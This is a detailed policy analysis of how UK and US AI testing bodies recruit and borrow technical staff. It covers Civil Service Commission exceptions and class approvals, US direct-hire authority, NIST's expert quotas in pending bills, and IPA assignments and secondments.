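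Before the AI summit of November 2023, the department obtained a class approval for the AI Taskforce, after making what the Civil Service Commission described as a secondment request. The approval covered a defined number of specialist jobs at or above the Pay Band 2 salary, and the stated reasons were urgency and doubt about how long the jobs would last. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) dates the Commission's pilot with the institute to 2024 and calls the approach novel, but probably only the conditions and the arrangement for relaxing them over time were new.

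The department first made a business case, arguing that the team had to be set up and working quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the jobs required specialised AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government. Exception 1 requires only the urgency argument, and the skills argument sounds more like Exception 4.

The Commission then set conditions, which it calls guardrails, on the kinds of job the institute could fill and how it chose people. Candidates had to go through technical and behavioural interviews. Exception 1 does not itself prescribe a particular assessment, although the Commission thinks departments using it should still be as open and fair as they can. The institute, however, had to follow a method agreed in advance.

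Within those conditions, the institute could choose its own people. It started with a small number of appointments, reported on each appointee, and met the Commission regularly. The Commission increased the number it allowed as it gained confidence in the reports. It calls this "earned autonomy" but does not give the number before or after the increase.

Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology adviser, said the process let the institute "compete successfully" for sought-after people. She had designed the scheme with the Commission, and neither reported how long hiring took, so it is hard to say how close the institute came to the one-week norm. It can't have come very close for any job that needed a new security clearance.

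### What the institute skips

The institute still tests and interviews its candidates, but avoiding a competition mainly lets it decide about them one at a time.

The duty to appoint the best candidate applies even to rolling recruitment, in which a department fills several jobs as applications arrive. By the end, the department must not have hired anyone who did worse than someone it passed over. An excellent engineer might finish the interviews on Tuesday and have to answer another employer by Friday, before the institute can know whether better people will apply next month. Under the class approval, the institute can make the offer on Wednesday, provided the engineer meets its standard.

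Departments also have more flexibility over pay in exceptional appointments. A department that wants to pay the winner of a competition more than 20% above the advertised salary must ask the Commission, because advertising the higher salary might have attracted better candidates. That concern doesn't arise with exceptional appointments, which are made without a competition.

People who would have applied later, or who never heard about the job, lose the right to have a panel compare them with the person appointed. The loss is smaller if the institute advertises widely, as it does for at least some research jobs.

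### Class and bulk approvals

The Commission gives a class approval before the department knows whom it will appoint. A bulk approval covers a group of named people, so the Commission can see who they are before it agrees. With either type, the department doesn't have to send a separate request for each person.

The Commission did not always distinguish bulk approvals from class approvals. *Civil service watchdog reports 600% increase in 'exceptional' appointments* (Dunton, 2021) describes what the Commission called bulk approvals during the pandemic. Public Health England first asked to bring 40 medically qualified staff into Covid testing centres. The agreement eventually allowed up to 1,500 people, in ranks up to deputy director, who could leave and return as demand changed. Nobody could have named them all at the start, so by today's definition this was closer to a class approval. The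 health department's agreement for 15 unpaid volunteers, whose usual salaries were above the Pay Band 2 level, looks more like a bulk approval as now defined.

The Public Health England case is the better precedent for the institute. The Commission approved a type of worker for an urgent purpose and raised the number as the need grew. An important difference is that testing centres were bound to close eventually, while the institute's work has no such end.

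Departments made 30,181 exceptional appointments in 2020-21, almost six times as many as the year before. About 20,000 of them were temporary staff for the 2021 census, though headlines linked the increase to Covid. The pandemic figures can therefore mislead anyone looking for a precedent on a larger scale.

Class approvals have spread since the pilot, and the Commission issued ten in 2024-25. One let the Ministry of Defence borrow Australians for its nuclear submarine programme for up to five years each, so that Australia could learn to build and run its own fleet. Another let the Central Digital and Data Office borrow technical specialists for up to two years. The submarine approval shows that the Commission can allow terms longer than two years for a whole class if it accepts the reason. The two-year limit comes from the Commission's own principles, and section 12 sets no limit.

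### Fifteen appointments in 2025

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* covers appointments reported between April and September 2025. It lists 33 people, of whom 15 joined the institute. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1.

| Programme | People | Exception | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 15 | Temporary appointment | 24 months |
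| Competition regulator's legal programme | 12 | Secondment | 5 to 8 months |
| Foreign Office research fellows | 4 | Secondment | 24 months |
| School improvement advisers | 1 | Secondment | 24 months |
| Digital secondments | 1 | Secondment | 6 months |

The other 18 people were all on secondment, so the institute was the only body on the list that used a class approval to employ people itself. In 2023, the department had asked for secondments instead. None of the 15 was on loan from an AI company or a university, at least in these posts.

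The job titles support the point about salary. Eight of the 15 suggest some seniority, with words such as "head", "lead" or "chief", but the others include plain research engineers and software engineers. One of the 15 is a chief information security officer, a role that government also employs other people to do. It is harder to argue that the skills don't exist elsewhere for that job than for designing tests of frontier models, so urgency may have been the better reason.

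The department reported nine of the 15 within the stated six months and the other six on 24 October, more than three weeks after the period ended. Those six may have started earlier and reached the Civil Service Commission in a late return. The Commission has since published a table for October 2025 to March 2026. If the six October names also appear there, adding its figures to the 15 would count them twice.

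The table also omits some of the institute's hires, namely people below the pay threshold, people whose names the department withheld, and anyone who won an open competition. Temporary appointments count under Exception 1 only if they were made without a fair and open competition, as all 15 of these were. The Commission counts secondments as exceptions even when the secondee won an open competition, so some of the 18 secondees may have faced more competition than the institute's staff did.

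The identical terms are the hardest part of the record to justify. The Commission allows up to two years, and the institute used the maximum every time, for a security chief and a research engineer alike. A candidate giving up a secure job would reasonably want the longest contract possible, but Exception 1 is for jobs that are urgent or short. By the autumn of 2025 the institute was two years old and had a continuing task, and each year it becomes harder to argue that there has been no time to hold a competition.

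Appointments under class approvals are also published more slowly than ordinary exceptions. Every month, the Civil Service Commission lists the exceptions it approves individually. *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (Civil Service Commission, 2025), for example, includes a nine-month extension for an inclusion adviser at the Department for Education. Appointments under class approvals are published only twice a year, so one reported in April 2025 could not have appeared in the public table until the autumn.

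### The Middleton appointment

Another DSIT appointment in 2024 showed why people worry about exceptions. Soon after Labour won the July election, the department made Emily Middleton director general of its planned digital centre without an open competition. A director general is one grade above a director. Middleton had previously been on loan to the Labour Party from the consultancy Public Digital.

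According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), a freedom of information reply, the department applied for approval of the appointment under Exception 4, citing highly specialist skills. The Commission instead approved it under Exception 1 because the role was temporary, with a fixed term of up to two years. The department said it would keep the length of the term under review while it finished designing the centre.

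Under Exception 4, the department would have had to show that Middleton's skills were hard to find in the civil service. After the change to Exception 1, it needed only to show that the job was too urgent or too brief for a competition, which a new government setting up a new centre could do fairly easily.

The rules do not bar people who have worked for a political party. But in an open competition for a director general, a Commissioner would have chaired the panel and the usual limits on the minister's contact with candidates would have applied. Using an exception removed those protections for a candidate who had recently worked with the minister's party. The department, as the employer, was also responsible for checking her background and dealing with any question of propriety. The Commission expects departments to do this thoroughly before they ask for approval, but does not do the checks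 itself.

Middleton may well have been the right person, and the urgency was plausible for the first few months. The length of the appointment is harder to defend, because a competition at that level takes perhaps half a year. An appointment of six or nine months would have let the work start while the department ran a competition.

Middleton's appointment and the institute's 15 were made under the same exception, in the same department, for the same maximum term. The Commission knew who Middleton was when it made its decision. It agreed to the institute's appointments under the class approval without knowing any names, but it had fixed how the institute would assess candidates. Knowing the name lets a regulator ask about political or commercial connections, while fixing the assessment makes it harder to appoint a friend who can't do the job. A class approval could provide both protections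 if it required the department to report serious conflicts of interest before making an offer. That would add little delay for most engineers.

The row soon spread to the department's other exceptions. In a separate reply, also titled *Response* (2024), DSIT counted 13 exceptions in July and three in August. One was at director general grade, almost certainly Middleton's. The other 15 were below the senior civil service, and the department said many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute. Without that breakdown, the total could have made technical staff look like political appointees.

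### The Commission's reviews

The Commission started two reviews in August 2024 after concern about the appointment of officials with Labour links (Civil Service World, *Appointments row*, 2024). One examined exceptions that departments had approved themselves in July and August, and the other the Commission's own handling of requests.

The review of departments found 550 exceptions in the two months, about half the number expected from the previous year's average. It found two breaches, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office. Some departments had taken the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner. A few had justified exceptions by citing budgets or headcount, which are irrelevant to the legal test.

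These results provide little evidence about Middleton's appointment. The review covered only appointments below the Pay Band 2 threshold, which excluded hers, and it did not reopen any individual decision. It also relied on what departments reported, and it came too early to catch the most common breach, extending an appointment without permission. The internal review was more relevant to her case. After that review, the Commission revised its request forms and began publishing senior exceptions monthly instead of once a year.

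The Civil Service Commission made six recommendations to departments, including better approval forms, challenge from more than one senior person, and a system for tracking when appointments end. Its *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (March 2026) reported that 52% of departments had carried them out fully and 48% in part. All 70 organisations replied, but these findings again rely on evidence that departments supplied about themselves.

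Closer checking would take more people than the Commission has. It appears to have a team of about 20, judging by its 2023-24 report, and that team also supports two other watchdogs. According to the 2024 review, complete assurance across 70 departments would require more resources. The Commission considered 442 exceptions in the first eleven months of 2025, including 176 at or above Pay Band 2 (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*). Class approvals are welcome partly because they save time for both the Commission and the institute, but that is also a reason to watch how carefully the Commission reads the reports.

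The recommendation on tracking matters most to a body whose staff all have fixed terms. The Department for Business and Trade, which the Commission cited as a good example, reviews each exception three months before it expires. That is slightly less time than the average competition took when the National Audit Office measured it. If the institute's 2025 recruits started at about the time they were reported, the earliest appointments will end in April 2027.

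## US direct hire, excepted appointments and expert quotas

American hiring powers usually cover whole occupations, often in every agency at once, whereas Britain's Civil Service Commission gave one institute permission to fill a set number of jobs. The best known American power, direct-hire authority, took its present form in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Its legal basis is section 3304 of title 5 of the US Code, the title that governs the federal civil service.

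### What direct hire skips

OPM can grant the authority on either of two grounds set out in its *Direct Hire Authority*. One is a severe shortage of candidates, which an agency might show with figures on vacancies, failed recruitment drives and declined offers. The other is a critical hiring need, which arises from an event such as a new law, a presidential directive or a disaster. OPM can find that either ground applies across the whole government, or an agency can request the authority for its own jobs and supply the evidence.

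An agency with direct-hire authority may hire any qualified applicant without regard to sections 3309 to 3318 of title 5, which contain the rules on ranking and veterans' preference.

Most other hiring rules still apply under direct hire. The agency must advertise on USAJOBS and give priority to well-qualified displaced federal employees. The recruit must meet the qualification standard, the citizenship requirement and the suitability checks, and normally serves a year's probation. The job keeps its grade and pay, since the waived sections deal with neither. Direct hire does not speed up vetting, but if an agency sends a written offer by the day an authority expires, OPM lets it appoint the candidate after the investigation ends.

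The qualification standard can be a poor fit for AI research jobs. When the US centre advertised for engineers and scientists to attack and defend AI agents, NIST classed the job as information technology, so applicants had to show IT-related experience of four general competencies, including customer service. Applicants could not qualify through education, so a doctorate in machine learning was not enough by itself, though the research done for it presumably counted as experience.

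Agencies cannot use direct hire to fill jobs in the excepted service. Congress put the power in a section that sets rules for the competitive service. Direct hire lets agencies skip the competitive examination, which excepted jobs do not require. Agencies fill many excepted jobs under Schedule A, a list of positions for which OPM considers ordinary examining impracticable. In an emergency, Schedule A lets an agency hire, for up to 60 days, anyone able to do the work.

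### Must the agency take the first qualified applicant?

For its report *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* (2021), the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that studies federal hiring and hears employees' appeals, asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) how agencies should choose among applicants who have not been ranked. OPM replied that agencies should pick qualified people in "an order that approximates order of receipt". OPM had used a version of this wording since 2009, mainly in letters approving individual agencies' requests. The board did not find the rule stated in the statute, the regulations or the handbook personnel staff rely on.

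OPM's reasoning is consistent with the law's purpose. If qualified people are scarce, an agency should take each one as it finds them, and a fixed order makes it harder for managers to use direct hire to avoid hiring veterans. But a fixed order is a poor way to staff a testing body, because an exceptional engineer who applies on the last day could lose the job to a competent one who applied earlier and also met the minimum standard.

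Agencies evidently wanted to choose among applicants. Of the 19 agency personnel chiefs who answered the board's questionnaire, 17 said their agencies used structured interviews for direct-hire jobs, and 18 said the authority helped them hire people they had actively recruited. OPM suggested setting a higher passing score instead, so that the first applicant to pass would be a good one. The centre's notice says NIST will refer every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official, and doesn't mention the order of applications. That official probably picks the person they want, which is useful to the centre but goes beyond what OPM says the authority is for.

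The British class approval handled the same problem more openly by fixing the assessment method in advance. American direct hire requires only a passing score and ties hiring to an advertised period, so an engineer who becomes available the week after a notice closes may have to wait for another notice.

### The AI authority of December 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, called for a rapid increase in government AI staff. On 29 December OPM responded with a government-wide direct-hire authority for AI jobs, citing a critical need. It covers GS-9 to GS-15, the top seven of the 15 grades on the main federal pay scale, so agencies can use it to hire fairly junior specialists as well as very senior ones.

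The authority covers four occupations: IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts. OPM requires the analysts' work to involve designing and developing machine-learning systems, so the authority is not a general route for hiring policy staff. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the White House's account of the recruitment drive, also lists data scientists and operations researchers. OPM covers those two under an older authority for scientific and technical jobs, which starts at GS-11.

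For staff whose work the direct-hire authority did not cover, such as recruiters or programme managers, OPM authorised temporary excepted appointments under Schedule A. Agencies could use these appointments, with modified qualification requirements, to fill jobs that supported the order. The Task Force gave the maximum length of an appointment as four years.

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The direct-hire authority appears to have survived, because OPM still listed it in August 2026 with its original end date of 31 December 2028, although OPM can end it at any time. This makes legal sense, since OPM's power to grant direct hire comes from section 3304 and the order only supplied the reason for using it. The listing still describes the authority as supporting Biden's order, which suggests that nobody has looked at the entry closely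 since the revocation.

The basis for the Schedule A appointments is weaker. OPM allowed them specifically to help carry out the order, and an agency would probably struggle to justify a new one for that purpose now.

### Hires in the AI Talent Surge

During the recruitment drive, which the Biden administration called the National AI Talent Surge, the government's technology fellowship programmes received nearly four times as many AI applications as in earlier periods. By the end of March 2024, five months after the order, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly, and fellowship programmes had added 22. By November the total had passed 250 "AI practitioners", according to OPM (2024).

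These figures are small for a civilian workforce of 2.2 million, and they don't show how many people could test an advanced model. The Task Force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters. Agencies reported their own numbers. OPM's later total refers to "practitioners", which may be a narrower group, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the number of hires made in between. Both figures count hires and don't show how many stayed for a year.

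Direct hire does not account for all of these hires. Only about 30% of job announcements for AI and related roles used some form of it, even though OPM had just made it easier to use. The public campaign, job fairs and fellowships presumably helped too. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and said they needed more than 350 beyond that.

Counting is difficult partly because the government had no occupational category for AI work. The law professor Daniel Ho, quoted by Stanford Law School, praised OPM for authorising direct hire but criticised its delay in producing such a category and a forecast of future needs. He warned that without them the surge could become a "talent blip". Two years later, the centre's researchers still had to apply as IT specialists.

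### Does direct hire save time?

In the board's 2021 study, 14 of the 19 personnel chiefs said direct hire was faster than other competitive hiring methods, and 15 said it improved the quality of the people hired. These are the opinions of officials who use the authority and want more freedom to use it. The board did not measure how long hiring took or how well the people hired performed.

The best measured result comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In work related to the Defense Department's research laboratories, GAO found that direct hire cut the median time to hire from 162.5 days to 80, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. OPM's planning document allots only about 16 days to the steps that direct hire removes, so the saving is much larger than would be expected from the rules alone.

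The gap may have several causes. The laboratories' ordinary hiring was unusually slow, and direct hire only brought it down to OPM's 80-day target for all agencies. Managers may also have used direct hire when they already had someone in mind, and those hires would have been quicker anyway. The laboratories also have direct-hire powers of their own, some with fewer conditions. According to GAO, they made 11,562 hires between the 2015 and 2017 financial years but used the government-wide authorities for only 789 of them. A civilian agency using the government-wide authorities will probably save less than 82 days.

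Eight of the personnel chiefs said security clearance delays hindered direct hire, and eight complained about OPM's limits on its use. Six said the process was still too long.

The evidence on the quality of hires is weaker. People who leave quickly may have been poor choices, so the board compared how many new employees left within three years. Direct hires left more often overall, but not when compared with other hires in the same occupation. This is some evidence that skipping the ranking does not lead to obviously worse choices. But about half of the direct hires in the study were nurses, and only about 1% were made by Commerce, NIST's parent department, so the results are weak evidence about hiring AI researchers.

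The effect on veterans is also hard to isolate. Veterans were 22% of people hired under the authority and 50% of those hired by other competitive routes. Much of this gap reflects the kinds of jobs involved, but the board found signs of lower veteran hiring in administrative occupations, which include IT.

Powers like this tend to spread. All forms of direct hire together rose from about 4% of competitive hires in the mid-2000s to 27% in 2018. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Workforce* (2019) found that alternatives to the traditional process made up 90% of hiring in the Defense Department's acquisition workforce from 2014 to 2018. When this much hiring bypasses the traditional process, its safeguards protect hardly anyone.

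The US government knows little about which of its hiring powers work. GAO's *Federal Hiring* counted 105 hiring authorities in use in the 2014 financial year, 20 of which accounted for 91% of appointments. OPM could not say whether agencies avoided the rest because they were ineffective or because agencies did not know about them. GAO recommended that OPM find out and simplify the list. OPM agreed, then told GAO in 2024 that it had created new authorities for AI. GAO responded that this was not the analysis it had requested, and as of March 2025 it had not received an update.

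### The authority the centre used

The US centre has recruited by direct hire, but probably not mainly under the AI authority of 2023. NIST had its own.

Since 1997 NIST has run an Alternative Personnel Management System, which replaces the usual federal grades with broad pay bands and gives managers more say over starting salaries. NIST (2011) announced a one-year trial of direct hire within that system for scientists and engineers in its third pay band and above. NIST (2012) made the power permanent, under the same section 3304 that OPM uses for other agencies, but left out three occupations, including information technology. NIST's *National Institute of Standards and Technology April 11, 2019* (2019) records the change that added all three.

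That change mattered for AI because the centre's research scientists and engineers apply for information technology jobs in the fourth and fifth bands, which NIST could fill by direct hire more than four years before Biden's order.

The wording of the centre's job notices also suggests that NIST relied on its own power. In them, NIST justifies direct hire by a "severe shortage of candidates" at NIST, whereas the 2023 authority rests on a critical hiring need. NIST says it also used direct hire in one notice for a social scientist to manage partnerships with AI companies. The AI authority doesn't list social science, but NIST's own power would cover the post if NIST counts it as a scientific job. The reason given in that notice is also a severe shortage, which is less plausible for social scientists than for people who can break into AI agents. The legal basis is still uncertain, because NIST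 also tells applicants that it hires directly where OPM has found a shortage or a critical need.

Even so, the centre's hiring did not look especially quick. NIST's *Open CAISI Position for an AI Research Scientist* shows that one post was open from 4 to 29 December 2025. Those 25 days are about twice what OPM's plan allows for advertising, although the holidays may explain the difference. Applicants had to fit their experience into a two-page résumé.

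NIST might fill the agent security job without ranking applicants against each other, and it may require the recruit to serve a one-year trial. The job then ends unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The notice says NIST may consider the person's performance and the agency's needs and goals, among other things. The appointment can last up to four years without a new competition.

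A hiring authority is also of little use when an agency isn't allowed to hire or can't afford to. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025) advertised for an AI supervisor in San Francisco and Washington, where the centre has its offices. Applications were open from 16 to 22 January 2025, and the federal hiring freeze began on the 20th. Direct hire did not exempt the job from the freeze, though GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* notes exemptions for national security jobs, which might have covered this one. There was no general freeze by the end of September 2026, but the centre's careers page listed two of its teams as not hiring, including the one that assesses frontier models, and gave no reason (NIST 2026).

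### Pooled hiring in the US Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM started the US Tech Force, which is meant to save time by recruiting technologists for many agencies at once, so that each agency doesn't have to advertise and assess candidates separately. OPM tests the applicants and puts those who pass on a shared list, from which agencies choose people for two-year jobs. OPM planned to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026 and to recruit again every year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*.

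Pooled hiring helps most when agencies want similar people. Ten departments that each need a software engineer can share one assessment, and someone who narrowly misses a job at the Treasury may get one at the State Department. An AI testing body gains less because it might need one person who can measure whether a model helps with virology and another who can find hidden behaviour in a trained network. A general test for early-career technologists is unlikely to identify either. The body could still use the shared candidate list to fill ordinary engineering jobs, which are a large part of the work.

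The programme came at the end of a year in which more than 300,000 people had left the federal government, so a full class of 1,000 would replace only a small fraction of them. It also brings in managers from private companies temporarily, and more than 20 technology companies help recruit for it and run it. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, presented moving between government and business as good for both. That may well be true for most agencies, but an agency that tests those companies' products has more reason to be careful.

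### A separate personnel system at Homeland Security

A department can also leave the ordinary hiring and pay system altogether. In December 2014, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to do this for cybersecurity staff. The department did not open its Cybersecurity Talent Management System until November 2021, because it first had to write regulations and design its own replacements for the usual job grades, tests and pay scales.

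Such a system may hire well once it exists, but it can't help a body that must start work within months. Even a smaller change was slow at NIST, which already had its own personnel system but took from 2012 to 2019 to add information technology to its permanent direct-hire power.

When Homeland Security wanted to hire 50 technologists quickly for a new AI Corps in 2024, it used direct hire, which was simpler than its own cyber hiring system. The choice suggests that a system built for one purpose can be too narrow for the next urgent need. It doesn't prove that the cyber system had failed, because that system was built for cybersecurity jobs and may not have suited people working on border security or air travel.

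### Fifteen experts outside the normal rules

Direct hire changes how an agency selects people but does not change their pay. H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, would let the centre depart from the normal rules on both selection and pay for a small quota of "critical technical experts". The wording is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

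The clause lets the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff regardless of any law on the "appointment, number, classification, or compensation of employees". The secretary would not need to advertise the jobs or rank the applicants, keep to limits on the number of such posts, or fit the jobs into a grade, and could set any salary up to the Vice President's. Vetting and the criminal laws on conflicts of interest would still apply, because neither falls under those four subjects.

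The clause gives the secretary a lot of freedom with few checks. Unlike the British class approval, it requires neither an agreed assessment nor a report on every appointee. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on gaps in the centre's staffing, but does not require the secretary to explain who got the 15 places or why. The limit of 15 is the main protection against patronage. It also makes the clause much less useful, because 15 people are hardly enough to staff a testing body, though they could lead one.

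Congress almost certainly doesn't intend the limit of 15 to cover the centre's whole staff, though the text could be read that way. The limit applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's general power to appoint the centre's officers and employees. But Congress used nearly the same words in an existing law for all of NIST, which employs far more than 15 people.

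NIST already has this power. Congress added it in August 2022, in a section of Title 15 of the U.S. Code called "Hiring critical technical experts". It allows 15 appointments across the whole agency on the same pay terms and expires on 9 August 2027. The new bill would give the centre 15 places of its own, so it would no longer have to compete with NIST's other laboratories for places.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, would also put the centre into law, but it would enlarge the existing NIST quota without reserving any of the places for AI. Senator Todd Young introduced the bill in February with three colleagues from both parties.

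| | Existing law | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the places | All of NIST | The centre | All of NIST |
| Maximum appointments | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| When the power ends | 9 August 2027 | Five years after the bill becomes law | 30 December 2035 |

The House bill protects the centre from rivals inside NIST. The Senate bill gives recruits more certainty, because someone hired in 2027 for a five-year project would not have to worry about whether Congress would renew the power before the project ended. Neither bill specifies what happens to people in post when the power ends.

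Obernolte thought 15 experts were too few. At the committee's meeting in June 2026, he proposed letting the centre hire as many as its mission required, but withdrew the amendment. He told colleagues that the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call. He also withdrew a proposal to raise the centre's authorised funding from $20 million a year to $100 million. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records that members then approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 and sent it to the full House, with the number of experts and the funding level still to be settled.

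The committee's vote may have been unanimous because it postponed the disputed issues, so it may not show how easily the bill will pass. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal basis with rules for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. That could give the staffing clause a better chance of reaching the floor, but it would make 15 jobs at a testing centre depend on the much larger dispute over whether states may regulate AI. If Congress passes none of these bills by August 2027, NIST will lose the places it already has.

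## Borrowed staff: secondments, IPA assignments and fellowships

A testing body that cannot hire a researcher may still be able to borrow them from their current employer. The researcher keeps their contract and a post to return to, and the body gets their skills without having to offer a long-term job. But the body then depends on the employer, which can usually end the loan.

These loans differ a good deal under their various names, so it helps to ask four questions about each one.

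| Arrangement | Who employs the person? | Who pays? | Who directs the work? | Where does the person return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK secondment | Home organisation | Home organisation, which the department may reimburse | The department | Home organisation |
| US IPA assignment, by detail | Home organisation | Negotiable | The federal agency | Home organisation |
| NIST guest researcher | Home organisation | Usually the home organisation or a grant | Both sides, through an agreed project | Home organisation |
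| Foundation-funded fellow | Usually the non-profit that runs the fellowship | The non-profit, from donations | The host office | Often nowhere fixed |

The terms for guest researchers are the least certain. CAISI offered "guest researcher arrangements" on its recruitment page in December 2025 but did not give the terms, so the table describes how NIST usually hosts outside scientists. The European Commission borrows staff from member states' governments as seconded national experts.

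Where borrowed staff will work next matters for their independence. A secondee has an employer to go back to and may not want to upset it. A fellow often has no old job waiting, so the host office may also be their next employer.

### The Taskforce's loans

The clearest loan of staff in the UK institute's early history was announced in September 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce said that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would join on secondment to develop tests of how frontier models affect society. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways to govern new technology. The same announcement named the non-profit as a partner of the Taskforce. Unlike most secondees, Siddarth and Huang would return to an organisation they ran, so its interests were largely their own.

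Yarin Gal's case is harder to classify. He became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, but the Taskforce did not call this a secondment. Oxford may have lent him, or the department may have employed him part-time. Either way, he had a post to return to, as did David Krueger, a Cambridge assistant professor who helped plan the research programme before the summit. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused his PhD and worked for the department, so he was not on loan.

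Hogarth promised that every appointment would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs people can take after leaving government. Such restrictions are poorly suited to secondees, whose next job is settled before they start in government.

Four of the five researchers just named kept a post elsewhere. That probably overstates how much the team relied on borrowed staff, because a progress report tends to name the best-known recruits. Others among the ten frontier researchers came from AI companies and seem to have left their old jobs. Still, the department first approached the Civil Service Commission to request secondments, so it evidently expected to borrow more people.

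By the next summer the institute was mostly employing people itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Appointments by exception between 19 August and 4 July 2024* (2024) lists five technical staff at the institute, none marked as a secondee. The only secondee on the list was a policy manager for AI. (The department counted 14 civil servants although the list has 15 rows, probably because a secondee doesn't become a civil servant.) The list covers less than seven weeks, but it is consistent with the 15 temporary contracts of 2025. Loaned staff seem to have helped the Taskforce start, and fixed-term contracts then supplied most of the team.

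### What the IPA allows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets US federal agencies exchange staff with certain outside organisations. To arrange an assignment, an agency signs a written agreement with the person and their home organisation. It doesn't need approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) limits which organisations can lend staff, and excludes companies. State, local and tribal governments qualify, as do accredited American universities and federally funded research and development centres (outside institutes that do research for the government). A non-profit qualifies if one of its main functions is providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities "concerned with public management".

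A person on an IPA assignment must have held a career job with the home employer for at least 90 days. An assignment can last two years, and the parties can extend it by two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months. Service counts as continuous despite a break of 60 days or less. Either side can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. If the person loses the home job, the assignment ends automatically.

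An IPA assignment can be an appointment, which makes the person a temporary federal employee on federal pay, or a detail, which leaves them employed by the lending organisation. The agency can reimburse all, some or none of the salary of someone on a detail. The four agencies reviewed in GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) used only details, and pay is a likely reason. A professor who earns $250,000 can keep that salary on a detail. However, officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told GAO that DARPA's own salary limits were among the biggest obstacles to using the programme.

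OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance advises that whichever side benefits more from an assignment should pay more of its cost, but allows exceptions when one side can't afford its share. A foundation can also pay, but it normally has to give the money to the organization lending the employee, because few agencies have the legal power to accept such gifts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025).

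The criminal laws on conflicts of interest apply to borrowed staff under either form. Assignees may not take part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or their home organisation have a financial interest. Someone on loan from a company or non-profit that sells tests could not help decide whether the centre buys them. Another law bans outside pay for government work. It doesn't cover the home salary, which the IPA permits, but a top-up from an AI company would presumably break it. After the loan, former assignees may not lobby the government on someone else's behalf about specific matters they worked on. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had turned down assignments because of such restrictions.

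Assignees can lead projects, hand out work and set deadlines, but they can't rate, reward or discipline federal employees. OPM also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent jobs, so an agency shouldn't use an assignment as a trial period.

Sources disagree on whether borrowing staff is faster than hiring them. The Institute for Law & AI gives an average of three to six months from the first paperwork to the start date, and sometimes a year, which is no better than the 101-day average for ordinary federal hiring. Officials at all four agencies, however, told GAO that loans were faster and easier than hiring. Both accounts may be right, because a second loan from the same lender should be much easier than the first. A first loan requires a certificate of eligibility for the lender, an agreement on costs and a review by both sides' lawyers. An agency can't certify a lender until it has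 a candidate, but the certificate is then permanent and other agencies can accept it.

GAO found that agencies mostly arranged staff loans through existing relationships, which also saves the time needed to advertise. For a testing body in a small field, this would favour the universities and non-profits that its staff came from.

### Three researchers, two testing bodies

Suppose three researchers have each spent two years building tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. One works at an American university, one at the non-profit evaluator METR and one at an AI company. The US centre and the UK institute each want to borrow all three for a year.

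| Home organisation | US centre, by IPA assignment | UK institute, by secondment |
|---|---|---|
| American university | Yes, from a career post | Yes |
| METR | Probably | Yes |
| AI company | No | Yes, but with serious conflicts |

A university researcher can join the US centre on an IPA assignment if their university job is a career post, such as a professorship or a permanent staff scientist position. OPM excludes students in temporary research jobs, so a doctoral student in Rajkumar's position could not have joined this way. Gal could not have either, because only American universities are eligible.

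METR, which was called ARC Evals when it became one of the Taskforce's first partners, is a less certain case. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is likely to be eligible, along with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. There is doubt because services to governments or universities must be one of the lender's main functions, and METR also tests models for AI companies. In practice, the agency that decides whether the lender qualifies is the one that wants the researcher, so it has a reason to say yes. OPM can step in later if the loan breaks the rules.

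The centre can't borrow staff from the company. The ban covers public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which have a social purpose written into their charters but still belong to shareholders. OpenAI combines a non-profit with a business, and the institute's lawyers thought it might conceivably qualify to lend a researcher, depending on which part employed them.

Instead, the centre could appoint the company's researcher as an expert or consultant, a status open to people from any employer. But experts may not do the work of an agency's regular employees, which at a testing centre includes testing models.

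All three could come to London, because the British exception for secondments does not bar companies from lending staff. The company's researcher would almost certainly earn enough that the loan would need the Civil Service Commission's approval.

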